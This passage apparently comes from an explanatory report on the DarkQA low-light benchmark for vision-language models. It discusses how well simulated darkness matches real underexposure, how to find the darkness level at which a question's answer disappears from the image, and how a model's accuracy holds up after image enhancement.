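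Other evidence suggests that simulated darkness resembles real darkness closely enough to be useful. Training on artificially darkened pictures improved accuracy on CODaN's real night images, and EgoNight's rendered videos separated strong models from weak ones much as its real videos did. Neither result tests DarkQA's own formulas. Park and colleagues left the gap between simulated and real darkness to later work in the first version of their paper, but added a comparison with pairs of real photographs in the revised version.

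The most useful comparison would look at the models' answers as well as the pixels. SNAP's real photographs of the same objects at many exposures make this possible. Researchers could darken a well-exposed SNAP picture by five stops with DarkQA's program and compare it with the real photograph taken at that exposure. If models made the same mistakes on both, the simulation would be a good substitute for underexposure. If they did better on the simulated version, the simulation would be too easy.

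### Finding the point where the answer disappears

DarkQA keeps the same correct answer to a question from L0 to L5, even if the image becomes too dark to contain it. To find the level where this happens, researchers could show people the images at each level and let them brighten each image as much as they liked. A second group would answer the same questions without images. If the first group does no better than the second on a question at some level, the image no longer contains the answer, at least for people. No one should see a room at a brighter level first, because they might remember the answer.

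A simulator's user knows exactly how much noise each picture contains, so they can calculate whether an object is still distinguishable, which real photographs do not allow. In the earlier example, the cup and the table differ by 2 photons per pixel and each pixel varies by 4.4. Averaging 100 pixels reduces the variation to 0.44, so the difference is clear. Averaging only four reduces it to 2.2, and the cup is hard to tell from the table. Large objects therefore remain visible in much darker pictures than small details do, so each question has its own limit on how dark the picture can be. Distance has a similar effect, since a person at 23 metres covers about 1/18 as many pixels as at 5.4 metres.

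The best combination of model and enhancement program gives a third estimate, which can only understate how much information remains in the dark pictures. LLaVA-OneVision-8B answered 75.7% of the questions correctly in full light and 66.0% on the noisy L5 pictures after enhancement. Unless much of the second score comes from guessing, most of the answers that the model can find in good light are still present at L5, and researchers would need to test darker levels to find where they disappear.
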